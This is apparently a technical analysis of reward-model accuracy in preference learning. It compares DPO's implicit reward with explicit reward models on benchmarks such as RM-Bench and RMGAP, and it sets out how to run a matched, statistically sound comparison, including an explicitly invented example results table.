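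Zhang and colleagues' remedy, DP3O, first trains an explicit preference model and then trains the policy partly on that model's probabilities instead of only on wins and losses. With an ordinary DPO label, a larger margin always lowers the loss. If the explicit model gives the preferred answer a 60% chance and the policy trains on that probability alone, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, so training stops pushing the policy to separate two nearly equal answers by their wording. Zhang and colleagues report that DP3O beat other methods that use fixed data and performed comparably to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. These results are for the finished policies, not the implicit reward. DP3O changes the labels but keeps the log-ratio, so the policy may still rely on particular tokens.

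Two other papers discuss rewards for parts of an answer, which developers can get by stopping the log-ratio sum early. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that such token-level rewards can fit the training data as well as explicit ones but often generalise poorly. It says that dividing one final outcome among many tokens produces a noisy training signal, a different reason from the one Razin and colleagues give. The alternative named in its title is to reward whole turns of a conversation. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points to a mismatch between training, which fits the score of the complete answer, and use, which relies on the scores of unfinished ones. Neither problem affects a comparison that scores only complete answers, so these papers aren't directly relevant to the gap in reward accuracy.

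*RMGAP* tests whether a reward depends on what the prompt asks for. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and, for each answer, a prompt that makes it the best choice. It therefore compares each pair of answers twice, with a different answer correct each time. A reward that depended only on the wording of the answers would get one of the two comparisons right and score exactly 50%.

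| Tulu 3 model, 8 billion parameters | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 65.1% | 62.4% | 59.2% | 63.9% | 62.7% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 56.4% | 56.0% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 55.4% |

The implicit reward scored only 5.4 points above that baseline, compared with 12.7 for the explicit reward. This is consistent with DPO's reward depending mostly on the words of the answer, but a reward that accounted for the prompts and scored style poorly could also reach 55%. The two published Tulu models share a backbone but may not have been trained on the same pairs.

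## Published models, and a benchmark on which DPO scores higher

The Tulu 3 results on RMGAP came from models that their developers had already trained and released. Scoring released models takes little compute, but whoever runs the benchmark has to accept the developers' data and settings. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made an unusually well-matched comparison of this kind in *RM-Bench*. They scored four pairs of models from the Tulu 2.5 family, and DPO's implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward in all four.

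### Subtle errors and misleading style

Many benchmarks take the preferred answer from a strong language model and the rejected one from a weak model. A reward can then score well by favouring the strong model's style. RM-Bench takes both answers from GPT-4o in most cases, and the rejected answer contains a subtle error.

The chat part has 183 factual questions. (A summary table gives 129, but the published accuracies are only possible with 183.) Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a good answer, and human annotators checked the result. In one example, the altered answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum "entanglement" instead of "superposition". For each of 529 maths problems and 228 coding problems, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. The safety part has 441 prompts, including harmful ones that a model should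 refuse and others that only sound alarming and should be answered.

Each answer comes in three styles: a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the preferred answer with every version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the preferred answer has the more elaborate style, and in the three "hard" ones, the rejected answer does. A reward that was always higher for the more elaborate answer would be 100% accurate on easy pairs and 0% accurate on hard ones.

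### Higher accuracy for DPO on four datasets

Liu and colleagues call the explicit reward models sequence classifiers. They scored each DPO model twice, once with its reference model and once using only the policy's log-probability.

| Training data | Explicit reward | DPO, with reference model | DPO, without reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
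| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

With the reference model, DPO leads by 2 to 5.3 points. All the scores are low, given that guessing gives 50%. Each comes from a single trained model, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

### How closely the Tulu models match

The models come from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compared DPO with reinforcement learning from a reward model. The policies and the reward models all started from Tulu 2 13B, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and both methods used the same preference data. Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and used all 20,465 pairs from Chatbot Arena.

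The public documentation is slightly inconsistent about which model training started from. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 13B RM* lists Tulu 2 13B as the base model in its metadata but describes the model as fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. The institute's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 DPO 13B* has the same line about Llama 2. Both cards also say that training started from the Tulu 2 suite, so the line probably refers to the original pretrained network. The two models were trained on UltraFeedback and are not among the eight in the table, but their cards agree with the paper's account of the whole family. A different initial checkpoint is therefore unlikely to explain DPO's lead.

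Differences in training settings are harder to rule out. Lambert and colleagues note that developers usually train explicit reward models for one pass over the data and DPO models, such as Tulu 2, for more. If Tulu 2.5 did the same, its DPO models saw each pair more often than the explicit models did. Liu and colleagues don't report learning rates, numbers of passes or $\beta$. They also give no accuracies on training pairs or on held-out pairs from the same source, so the explicit models may have learned their own training data poorly.

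One result from the same family seems to support this suspicion. The 13B explicit reward trained on UltraFeedback scored 47.8% on RM-Bench, which is worse than guessing, while Tulu 2 DPO 13B, an earlier model also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 63.8%. But when Ivison and colleagues used the explicit reward to train a policy with PPO, the policy averaged 62.2 over their benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for DPO on the same data. That policy was the best in their comparison of the two methods on five datasets. A low score on RM-Bench therefore doesn't show that a reward model failed to learn anything useful.

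The same reversal occurs on the four datasets in the table. PPO policies scored 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than DPO policies on average, although the explicit rewards used to train them did worse on RM-Bench. PPO trains on answers the policy generates during training, which could make up for a less accurate reward. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' scores on RM-Bench and the performance of the resulting policies, but the p-value is 0.07, so this is fairly weak evidence.

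### A lead mostly in chat

The full results for the eight models show where DPO gained its lead. These are averages over the four training datasets.

| Domain | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 53.6% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Code | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| Maths | 51.0% | 51.4% |

About 70% of DPO's overall lead comes from chat, which has the fewest prompts. All four comparisons use the same 183 questions, so DPO's four wins are not independent evidence. Still, a ten-point difference is too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone. On maths and code, both kinds of reward score close to chance, so these results are little help in judging which parameterisation is better.

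The results by style are less uniform. Each cell shows accuracy on easy, normal and hard pairs, averaged over the four domains.

| Training data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2 / 61.4 / 49.7% | 53.6 / 63.0 / 69.6% |
| StackExchange | 86.7 / 60.3 / 23.7% | 79.5 / 63.0 / 37.2% |
| Nectar | 61.5 / 55.5 / 45.4% | 86.7 / 64.3 / 25.4% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0 / 54.2 / 15.5% | 82.8 / 60.2 / 29.5% |

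DPO scores higher on hard pairs after three kinds of training but 20 points lower after training on Nectar. A high score on hard pairs can be misleading. The DPO model trained on HH-RLHF did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that it favours plainer answers. That preference raises the score whenever the rejected answer is the more elaborate one, whether or not the model detects the error.

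The normal pairs test content better, because both answers have the same style. DPO scores higher on them after all four kinds of training. On normal chat pairs, its average accuracy is 71.0%, compared with 57.3% for the explicit reward. Greater resistance to style therefore can't fully explain DPO's higher accuracy.

### What could explain the lead

The way Liu and colleagues made the chat pairs may favour a log-ratio. In the short version of the Schrödinger example, the two answers differ in a single word. As with "boyfriend" and "brother" in the two summaries, only that word and the few after it affect the implicit reward margin. An explicit reward model has to preserve that difference in the hidden vector at the end of the answer. DPO's dependence on particular tokens, which seems to hurt it on paraphrases, could help it here. This would fit Razin and colleagues' finding that the implicit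 reward also scores higher on RewardBench code, where Lambert and colleagues say many pairs differ by only one or two tokens.

This explanation is incomplete. The pretrained network may well give the right word, "superposition", a higher probability, but subtracting the reference model removes that advantage. DPO training must have shifted the probabilities further towards the right word, and it isn't obvious how training on conversations from HH-RLHF would do that. Separate scores for the short pairs would help to test the explanation, because the longer versions differ in more of their wording, but the published tables combine all three styles.

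The kind of distribution shift could also matter. The training pairs record which answer people or GPT-4 preferred, or which got more votes on a website, while in most RM-Bench pairs the worse answer is the one with a deliberate or accidental error. Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward sometimes does better when the subject changes, but Lin and colleagues found that it usually does worse on data from other sources. Because RM-Bench contains no pairs from the training sources, it can't show whether the DPO models transferred better to a new task or had learned more from their training data.

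Based on the available results, the initial checkpoint is an unlikely cause of DPO's lead, most of which is in chat. The results don't show how much of the lead comes from the way the chat pairs were constructed and how much from training settings or distribution shift. Ivison and colleagues released the models and datasets, so other researchers could measure accuracy on the training pairs and on pairs left out of the smaller training samples. If the explicit reward models ranked these pairs as well as the DPO models did, poor training would be a much less likely explanation.

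### Scoring with no reference model, or the wrong one

Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model explains DPO's advantage, because the DPO models' accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points when scored without it. The drop shows that a model trained with a reference term needs that term for scoring, but not why the complete implicit reward beats a reward head. Finding out why would require training a policy without a reference model, as Razin and colleagues did in one of their controls.

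Length probably accounts for some of the drop, because raw log-probabilities favour short answers. The short chat answers in RM-Bench average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 350 to 490, so the short answer will nearly always score higher. Raw log-probability therefore ranks most hard pairs correctly and most easy pairs incorrectly, which pulls its average accuracy towards 50% whatever the policy has learned about the content.

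Lambert and colleagues found similar drops on RewardBench. When they left out the reference model, average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 18 points across 14 DPO models. Tulu 2 DPO 13B fell from 78.8% to 62.9%. Its accuracy on safety fell by 36.5 points, while its accuracy on reasoning rose by 2.2.

Using the wrong reference model can be even worse. Lambert and colleagues tried a similar but different base model and found that accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. They give no figures for this test, but the formula shows why it can happen. With a wrong reference model $\pi_{\text{wrong}}$, the log-ratio becomes

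$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{wrong}}(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{wrong}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The first term on the right measures what DPO training changed. The second measures the difference between two reference models, which doesn't depend on the preference data and can easily be larger than the first term.

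In the earlier example, the DPO policy gave the careful answer a log-probability of −40 and the glib answer −33. With the correct reference model, the log-ratios were 2 and −3. If the reference is replaced by another model that gives the answers −37 and −33, the log-ratios become −3 and 0, and the ranking reverses even though the policy is the same.

This mistake is easy to make with published models. Lambert and colleagues point out that some DPO releases don't clearly document whether the reference was a pretrained model or a supervised checkpoint. A poor score for such a model may result from using the wrong reference. The Tulu 2.5 comparison probably avoids this problem, since Liu and colleagues used the checkpoint from which Ivison and colleagues had trained the policies.

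### The Tulu 3 models and the limits of leaderboards

The order is reversed on *RMGAP*, published in May 2026. The explicit Tulu 3 8B reward model chose the better answer in 62.68% of pairs, compared with 55.38% for Tulu 3 8B DPO. When choosing the best of four answers, the explicit model was right 39.26% of the time and the DPO model 31.07%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The two models may have been trained on different preference pairs, so the 7.3-point gap on pairs could come from the data and is not good evidence about the parameterisation.

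Data alone can produce a gap of this size. Lambert and colleagues compared Zephyr 7B alpha and Zephyr 7B beta, two chat models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. According to them, the models differ only in how the developers filtered the dataset. On RewardBench's safety pairs, alpha's implicit reward scored 74.3% and beta's scored 61.0%, a gap of 13.3 points.

The benchmarks also test different abilities. On RM-Bench, a reward should score the correct answer above the one with an error, whatever their style. On RMGAP, the prompt implies a preferred style, and the reward should give the highest score to the answer that fits it. A reward that ignored style completely could do well on RM-Bench's hard pairs but would do no better than chance on RMGAP. Even a perfectly matched pair of models might therefore rank differently on the two benchmarks.

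Comparing scores from unmatched models can be misleading. The best model on RM-Bench's leaderboard, an explicit reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 70.1%, while Tulu 2 DPO 13B, which is based on the older Llama 2, scored 63.8%. The explicit reward model is ahead here, but DPO is ahead in the four comparisons within Tulu 2.5. The two leaderboard models differ in backbone, size and training data, so their scores are little evidence of whether a log-ratio has enough capacity to represent the preferences. The leaderboards also omit training accuracy, which is needed for any argument about capacity.

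## How to run the comparison so that a gap can be interpreted

A gap between unmatched models has too many possible explanations, but even matched experiments differ in how closely they match the two models. The four matched experiments in the table all started both models from the same checkpoint and trained them on the same pairs.

| Study | Also equal | Different for each model | Accuracy on training pairs | Seeds | Further checks |
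|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | learning rate, batch size, passes, order of pairs | only DPO's $\beta$ | batch by batch during one pass | 4 | three model sizes |
| Lin and colleagues | default settings of one software library | learning rate, passes | described as comparable, no figures | 3 | separate prompt and response shifts |
| Swamy and colleagues | one pass | learning rate, batch size | no figures | 3 | implicit reward without a reference model |
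| Razin and colleagues | learning rate, batch size, passes | only DPO's $\beta$ | above 99.3% for both | 3 | other learning rates and $\beta$, no reference model, averaged hidden vectors |

None of the four studies both chose settings separately for each model and measured training accuracy. A single experiment could do both and add a few controls.

### Preparing the data and the models

The data should be split into four sets: training pairs, tuning pairs for choosing the settings, test pairs for the final result, and probe pairs for the controls with frozen networks. Pairs that share a prompt should go in the same set, because otherwise the models may see test answers during training. Keeping only one pair per prompt simplifies the controls and the statistics.

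The DPO model and the reward model start from the same checkpoint, and a frozen copy of it serves as DPO's reference model. Computing the implicit rewards of a few hundred answers before the first update is a useful check. They should all be zero, apart from rounding, and the DPO loss should be 0.693. Any other result suggests that the reference model is wrong or that the code runs it differently from the model being trained. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can cause such a difference. Huang and colleagues disabled it because it makes log-probabilities impossible to reproduce.

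The end of the answer needs care because the reward head takes its score there. Huang and colleagues advise against using the end-of-text token as padding too, the filler that makes all the answers in a batch the same length. Training code ignores padding, so it would also ignore the real end of the answer, and the model would not learn to stop during supervised fine-tuning. In DPO, the same mistake would remove the probability of stopping from the implicit reward. Moving the padding from right to left matters much less. It changed the average score of their 6.9B reward model by about 0.0005.

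If the code cuts off a long answer, the reward head has to compute its score at the cutoff, in the middle of the text. Razin and colleagues left out every example whose prompt or answer was longer than 512 tokens. This avoids the problem, but their results don't cover long answers.

### Giving both models an equal search

Each model needs its own search for a good learning rate, and both searches should have the same number of runs. Lin and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for the reward head, but 27 combinations for DPO because they also tried three values of $\beta$.

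A longer search is more likely to find a good setting, but also more likely to pick one whose measured accuracy is too high by chance. If all the settings were equally good and each measured accuracy had an independent random error of 0.5 points, the best of nine results would be about 0.7 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 1 point too high. In practice the bias is smaller, because all the runs use the same tuning pairs and share some of their errors. In this case the bias would have favoured DPO, which still did worse on UltraFeedback. Measuring the final accuracy on separate test pairs removes the bias.

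With 20 runs for each model, the DPO search could cover five learning rates and four values of $\beta$. The reward model has no $\beta$, but its head starts from random weights while its backbone is pretrained, so its search could cover five learning rates for the backbone and four for the head. If either model's best result is at the edge of its search range, the search should continue beyond that edge, and the other model should get extra runs too.

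The best $\beta$ can depend on the length of training. In the Gemma-7B search by Lin and colleagues, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, DPO with $\beta = 0.03$ was 1.3 points more accurate than with $\beta = 0.1$ after two passes, but 0.7 points less accurate after three. A sweep over $\beta$ with two passes would therefore have chosen a different value than a sweep with three. The published results don't show how much these accuracies vary between seeds, so part of the reversal may be noise.

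A search of this size is practical for small models. Lin and colleagues trained a 2B reward model on UltraFeedback in about 12 GPU-hours and a 7B model in 36. DPO took about twice as long because it made two passes over the data. With the 2B model, 40 runs of two passes each would take about 960 GPU-hours.

The search also has to compare settings by the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues tuned DPO extensively and report higher scores for its summaries than earlier work did, but the settings that produce the best summaries don't necessarily produce the most accurate implicit reward.

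### Measuring accuracy at every checkpoint

Several times during each pass, the experimenter should save both models and score a fixed sample of training pairs and all the tuning pairs. Comparing the models at their best checkpoints on the tuning pairs shows which reward a developer should use. A second comparison uses checkpoints at which both models rank the same share of training pairs correctly, say 90%. If a gap in accuracy on the tuning pairs remains, it can't simply be due to DPO having learned less of its training data.

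If DPO's training accuracy is still rising at the end of a run, the run was too short to support any conclusion about capacity. A flat curve is better evidence, but it may only mean that the updates have become tiny. This can happen with the cosine schedule that Huang and colleagues used, which gradually lowers the learning rate during training. Restarting from the last checkpoint with a higher learning rate would show whether the model can still improve.

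Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward margins, which matters if the reward will later train a policy through reinforcement learning. The two rewards have different scales, so Razin and colleagues divided each model's margins by the standard deviation of its rewards. They then averaged the absolute values, which gave 1.01 for the explicit reward and 0.81 for the implicit one on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. This average counts a large margin in the wrong direction as much as one in the right direction. After training on maths, the explicit reward still averaged 0.88 on UltraFeedback pairs, although it ranked only 48.7% of them correctly. An average that kept the signs would reflect these ranking errors.

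### Splitting the results by length

Two rewards with similar accuracies can fail on different pairs. Length is a likely cause, because the implicit reward adds up a term for every token and preferred answers are often longer. The test results should therefore show each reward's accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred answer is longer, about equal in length, or shorter. For example, if the preferred answer is longer in 60% of pairs and shorter in the rest, a reward that always favoured the longer answer would score 60% overall, but 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

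Other divisions of the data can matter as much. Huang and colleagues' 1B explicit reward model ranked 50.8% of pairs correctly in one batch of annotations and 77.1% in another. Testing the two kinds of reward on different mixtures of these batches could produce a gap even if both rewards were equally good.

### Three controls for memorisation and lost information

| Control | What trains | What it measures |
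|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | all the weights of both models | how much each model can memorise |
| Head on the frozen starting backbone | only the head | what a linear layer can read before preference training |
| Head on the frozen DPO policy | only a new head | whether the information is still readable after DPO |

None of the four papers describes a run with shuffled labels or a new head on a frozen DPO policy. Both take little compute compared with the search for settings.

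For the first control, the experimenter swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the training pairs and retrains both models with their best settings. The labels then carry no information about quality, so a model can score well above 50% on the training pairs only by memorising particular pairs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard image classifiers can fit completely random labels.

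Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied a similar idea to probes, small classifiers that take a language model's hidden vectors as input. Their control task gives each word a random label, so a probe can learn it only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. By analogy, a reward model that fits 99% of the real labels and 97% of the shuffled ones has a selectivity of 2 points, and its training accuracy is almost no evidence about the backbone. If it fits 99% of the real labels but only 60% of the shuffled ones, the real labels must follow some pattern, though that pattern could be length or style rather than quality.

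Shuffled labels can also help test whether DPO misranks pairs because the policy lacks capacity. If the policy can fit almost any labels on these pairs, that explanation is unlikely.

This control works best with one pair per prompt. Four answers to a prompt form six pairs, and there are $2^6 = 64$ ways to label them. Only 24 of these match a ranking of the four answers. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no reward can fit. Low training accuracy could then come from the cycles rather than a limited ability to memorise.

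The second control freezes the starting backbone and trains only a reward head on the probe pairs. Even a linear head can memorise a small dataset. If the hidden vector has 2,048 entries, the head has 2,048 weights, and each pair adds one linear condition on them. The head can therefore fit any labels on 2,000 pairs, as long as the differences between the hidden vectors, one per pair, are linearly independent. Its accuracy on the test pairs is the useful figure, preferably after training on many more pairs than it has weights.

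The maximum-margin separator that Razin and colleagues computed for their agreement test comes closest to this control. The existence of a separator proves little when there are only 80 training pairs. Its success on paraphrases is better evidence, but telling agreement from disagreement is much easier than telling a good chat answer from a slightly worse one.

In the third control, the experimenter freezes the finished DPO policy and trains a new reward head on its hidden vectors, using the same probe pairs. If this head does as well on the test pairs as the head on the starting backbone, DPO has not erased the information. If it does worse, DPO training has made the information harder for a linear layer to read. The probe pairs must be new to the policy, because a policy that has memorised its training pairs may encode the winners in its hidden vectors in a way that doesn't carry over to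 other pairs.

A good result in the third control doesn't prove that the policy could have used the information, because only the head reads the hidden vector after the complete answer.

### Calculating the uncertainty of a gap

Both rewards rank the same test pairs, so the uncertainty of the gap depends on the pairs on which only one of them is right. Let $b$ be the share that only the explicit reward ranks correctly, $c$ the share that only the implicit reward ranks correctly, and $n$ the number of pairs. The gap is $b-c$, and its standard error is

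$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose that only the explicit reward is right on 12% of pairs and only the implicit reward on 9%. The gap is 3 points, and its uncertainty depends on the number of pairs:

| Test pairs | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 points | −3.3 to 9.3 |
| 500 | 2.0 points | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points | 1.0 to 5.0 |

Suppose the explicit reward is 75% accurate and the implicit reward 72%. With 500 pairs the result is inconclusive, because the confidence interval for the gap includes zero. With 2,000 it favours the explicit reward. Treating the accuracies as results from two separate test sets would give a standard error of 1.4 points at 2,000 pairs. Comparing the rewards pair by pair reduces it to 1.0 because it removes the effect of pairs that are easy or hard for both. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gap would require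 about 16,000 pairs, if the rewards disagreed at a similar rate.

Razin and colleagues found a 10.6-point gap on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which is large enough to be convincing even with 200 pairs. If the two rewards' errors were unrelated, the standard error of the gap for a single model would be about 4.6 points.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a prompt, a better method is the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's pairs together, computes the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of these gaps estimates the uncertainty.

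Training with another seed also changes the gap. In Lin and colleagues' main results, the held-out accuracy of the implicit reward varied more between seeds than that of the explicit reward in all nine combinations of model and training set. With Mistral-7B and HH-RLHF, the standard deviation was 2.2 points for the implicit reward and 0.1 for the explicit one. Razin and colleagues found the opposite on RewardBench maths after training on chat, where the standard deviation was 0.8 points for the implicit reward and 4.1 for the explicit one. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of this variation, but neither reward is always more stable.

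Within each seed, both models should train on the pairs in the same order, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Suppose that five seeds give gaps of 3.4, 2.1, 3.9, 2.6 and 3.0 points. The mean is 3.0, the standard deviation is 0.70, and the standard error from training is $0.70/\sqrt5 = 0.31$. With the standard error of 1.0 from the test pairs, the total is about $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.31^2} = 1.05$. More seeds would hardly reduce this total, because every seed uses the same test pairs.

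### Reading an invented set of results

In this example, an experimenter trains both models on 20,000 pairs, freezes the networks, trains the heads on 10,000 probe pairs, and tests everything on 2,000 pairs. The hidden vectors have 2,048 entries. The table shows the run with a gap of exactly 3 points. The last two columns separate the 1,200 test pairs in which the preferred answer is longer from the 800 in which it is not.

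| Model | Training | All test pairs | Preferred longer | Preferred not longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 94% | 75% | 79% | 69% |
| Implicit reward | 93% | 72% | 81% | 58.5% |
| Explicit, shuffled labels | 71% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Implicit, shuffled labels | 74% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Head on starting backbone | probe pairs | 68% | 72% | 62% |
| Head on DPO policy | probe pairs | 74% | 78% | 68% |

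The experimenter checked the training before looking at the gap. All the implicit rewards were zero at the start, so the reference model was correct. The best settings lay inside the search ranges, and restarting with a higher learning rate didn't raise DPO's training accuracy. A badly chosen learning rate or too short a run is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

The explicit reward is ahead by 3 points on the full set of test pairs, with a standard error of 1.0. It is also ahead with each of the five seeds, so chance is also an unlikely explanation for the gap.

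DPO correctly ranks 93% of its training pairs, almost as many as the explicit reward, and 90% of those in which the preferred answer is not longer. The log-ratio can therefore express nearly all of these preferences, including those for shorter answers. With shuffled labels, DPO reaches only 74% and the explicit model 71%, so memorising individual pairs can't account for all of the fit to the real labels. DPO fits the shuffled labels slightly better, so this test gives no sign that its log-ratio is less flexible than the explicit reward.

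Splitting the pairs by length shows where the two rewards differ. When the preferred answer is longer, DPO's implicit reward is 2 points more accurate. It alone is right on 104 of these pairs and the explicit reward alone on 80, so the standard error is 1.1 points and the lead may be chance. When the preferred answer is not longer, the implicit reward alone is right on 76 pairs and the explicit reward alone on 160. That puts the implicit reward 10.5 points behind, with a standard error of 1.9. On new pairs, the implicit reward seems to favour longer answers more than the explicit reward does, even though it learned the training pairs that go against this preference.

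The heads on frozen networks show whether DPO lost the information it needed. Accuracy rises from 68% on the starting backbone to 74% on the DPO policy, so preference training made the information easier to read. On the pairs in which the preferred answer is not longer, the head on the DPO policy gets 68%, while the policy's implicit reward gets 58.5%. The extra pairs the head was trained on may explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it, because the head on the starting backbone was trained on the same pairs and gets only 62%.

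The experimenter can conclude that DPO's implicit reward generalises worse on these data, mostly because it relies more on length. Limited capacity could still be a cause if no single setting of the policy's weights ranks both the training and the test pairs well. Adding training pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred and retraining both models would test this. If DPO then matches the explicit reward in both length groups, a capacity limit is very unlikely. If DPO improves on pairs where the shorter answer is preferred but gets worse on the others, and further training doesn't help, a capacity limit is a plausible explanation.
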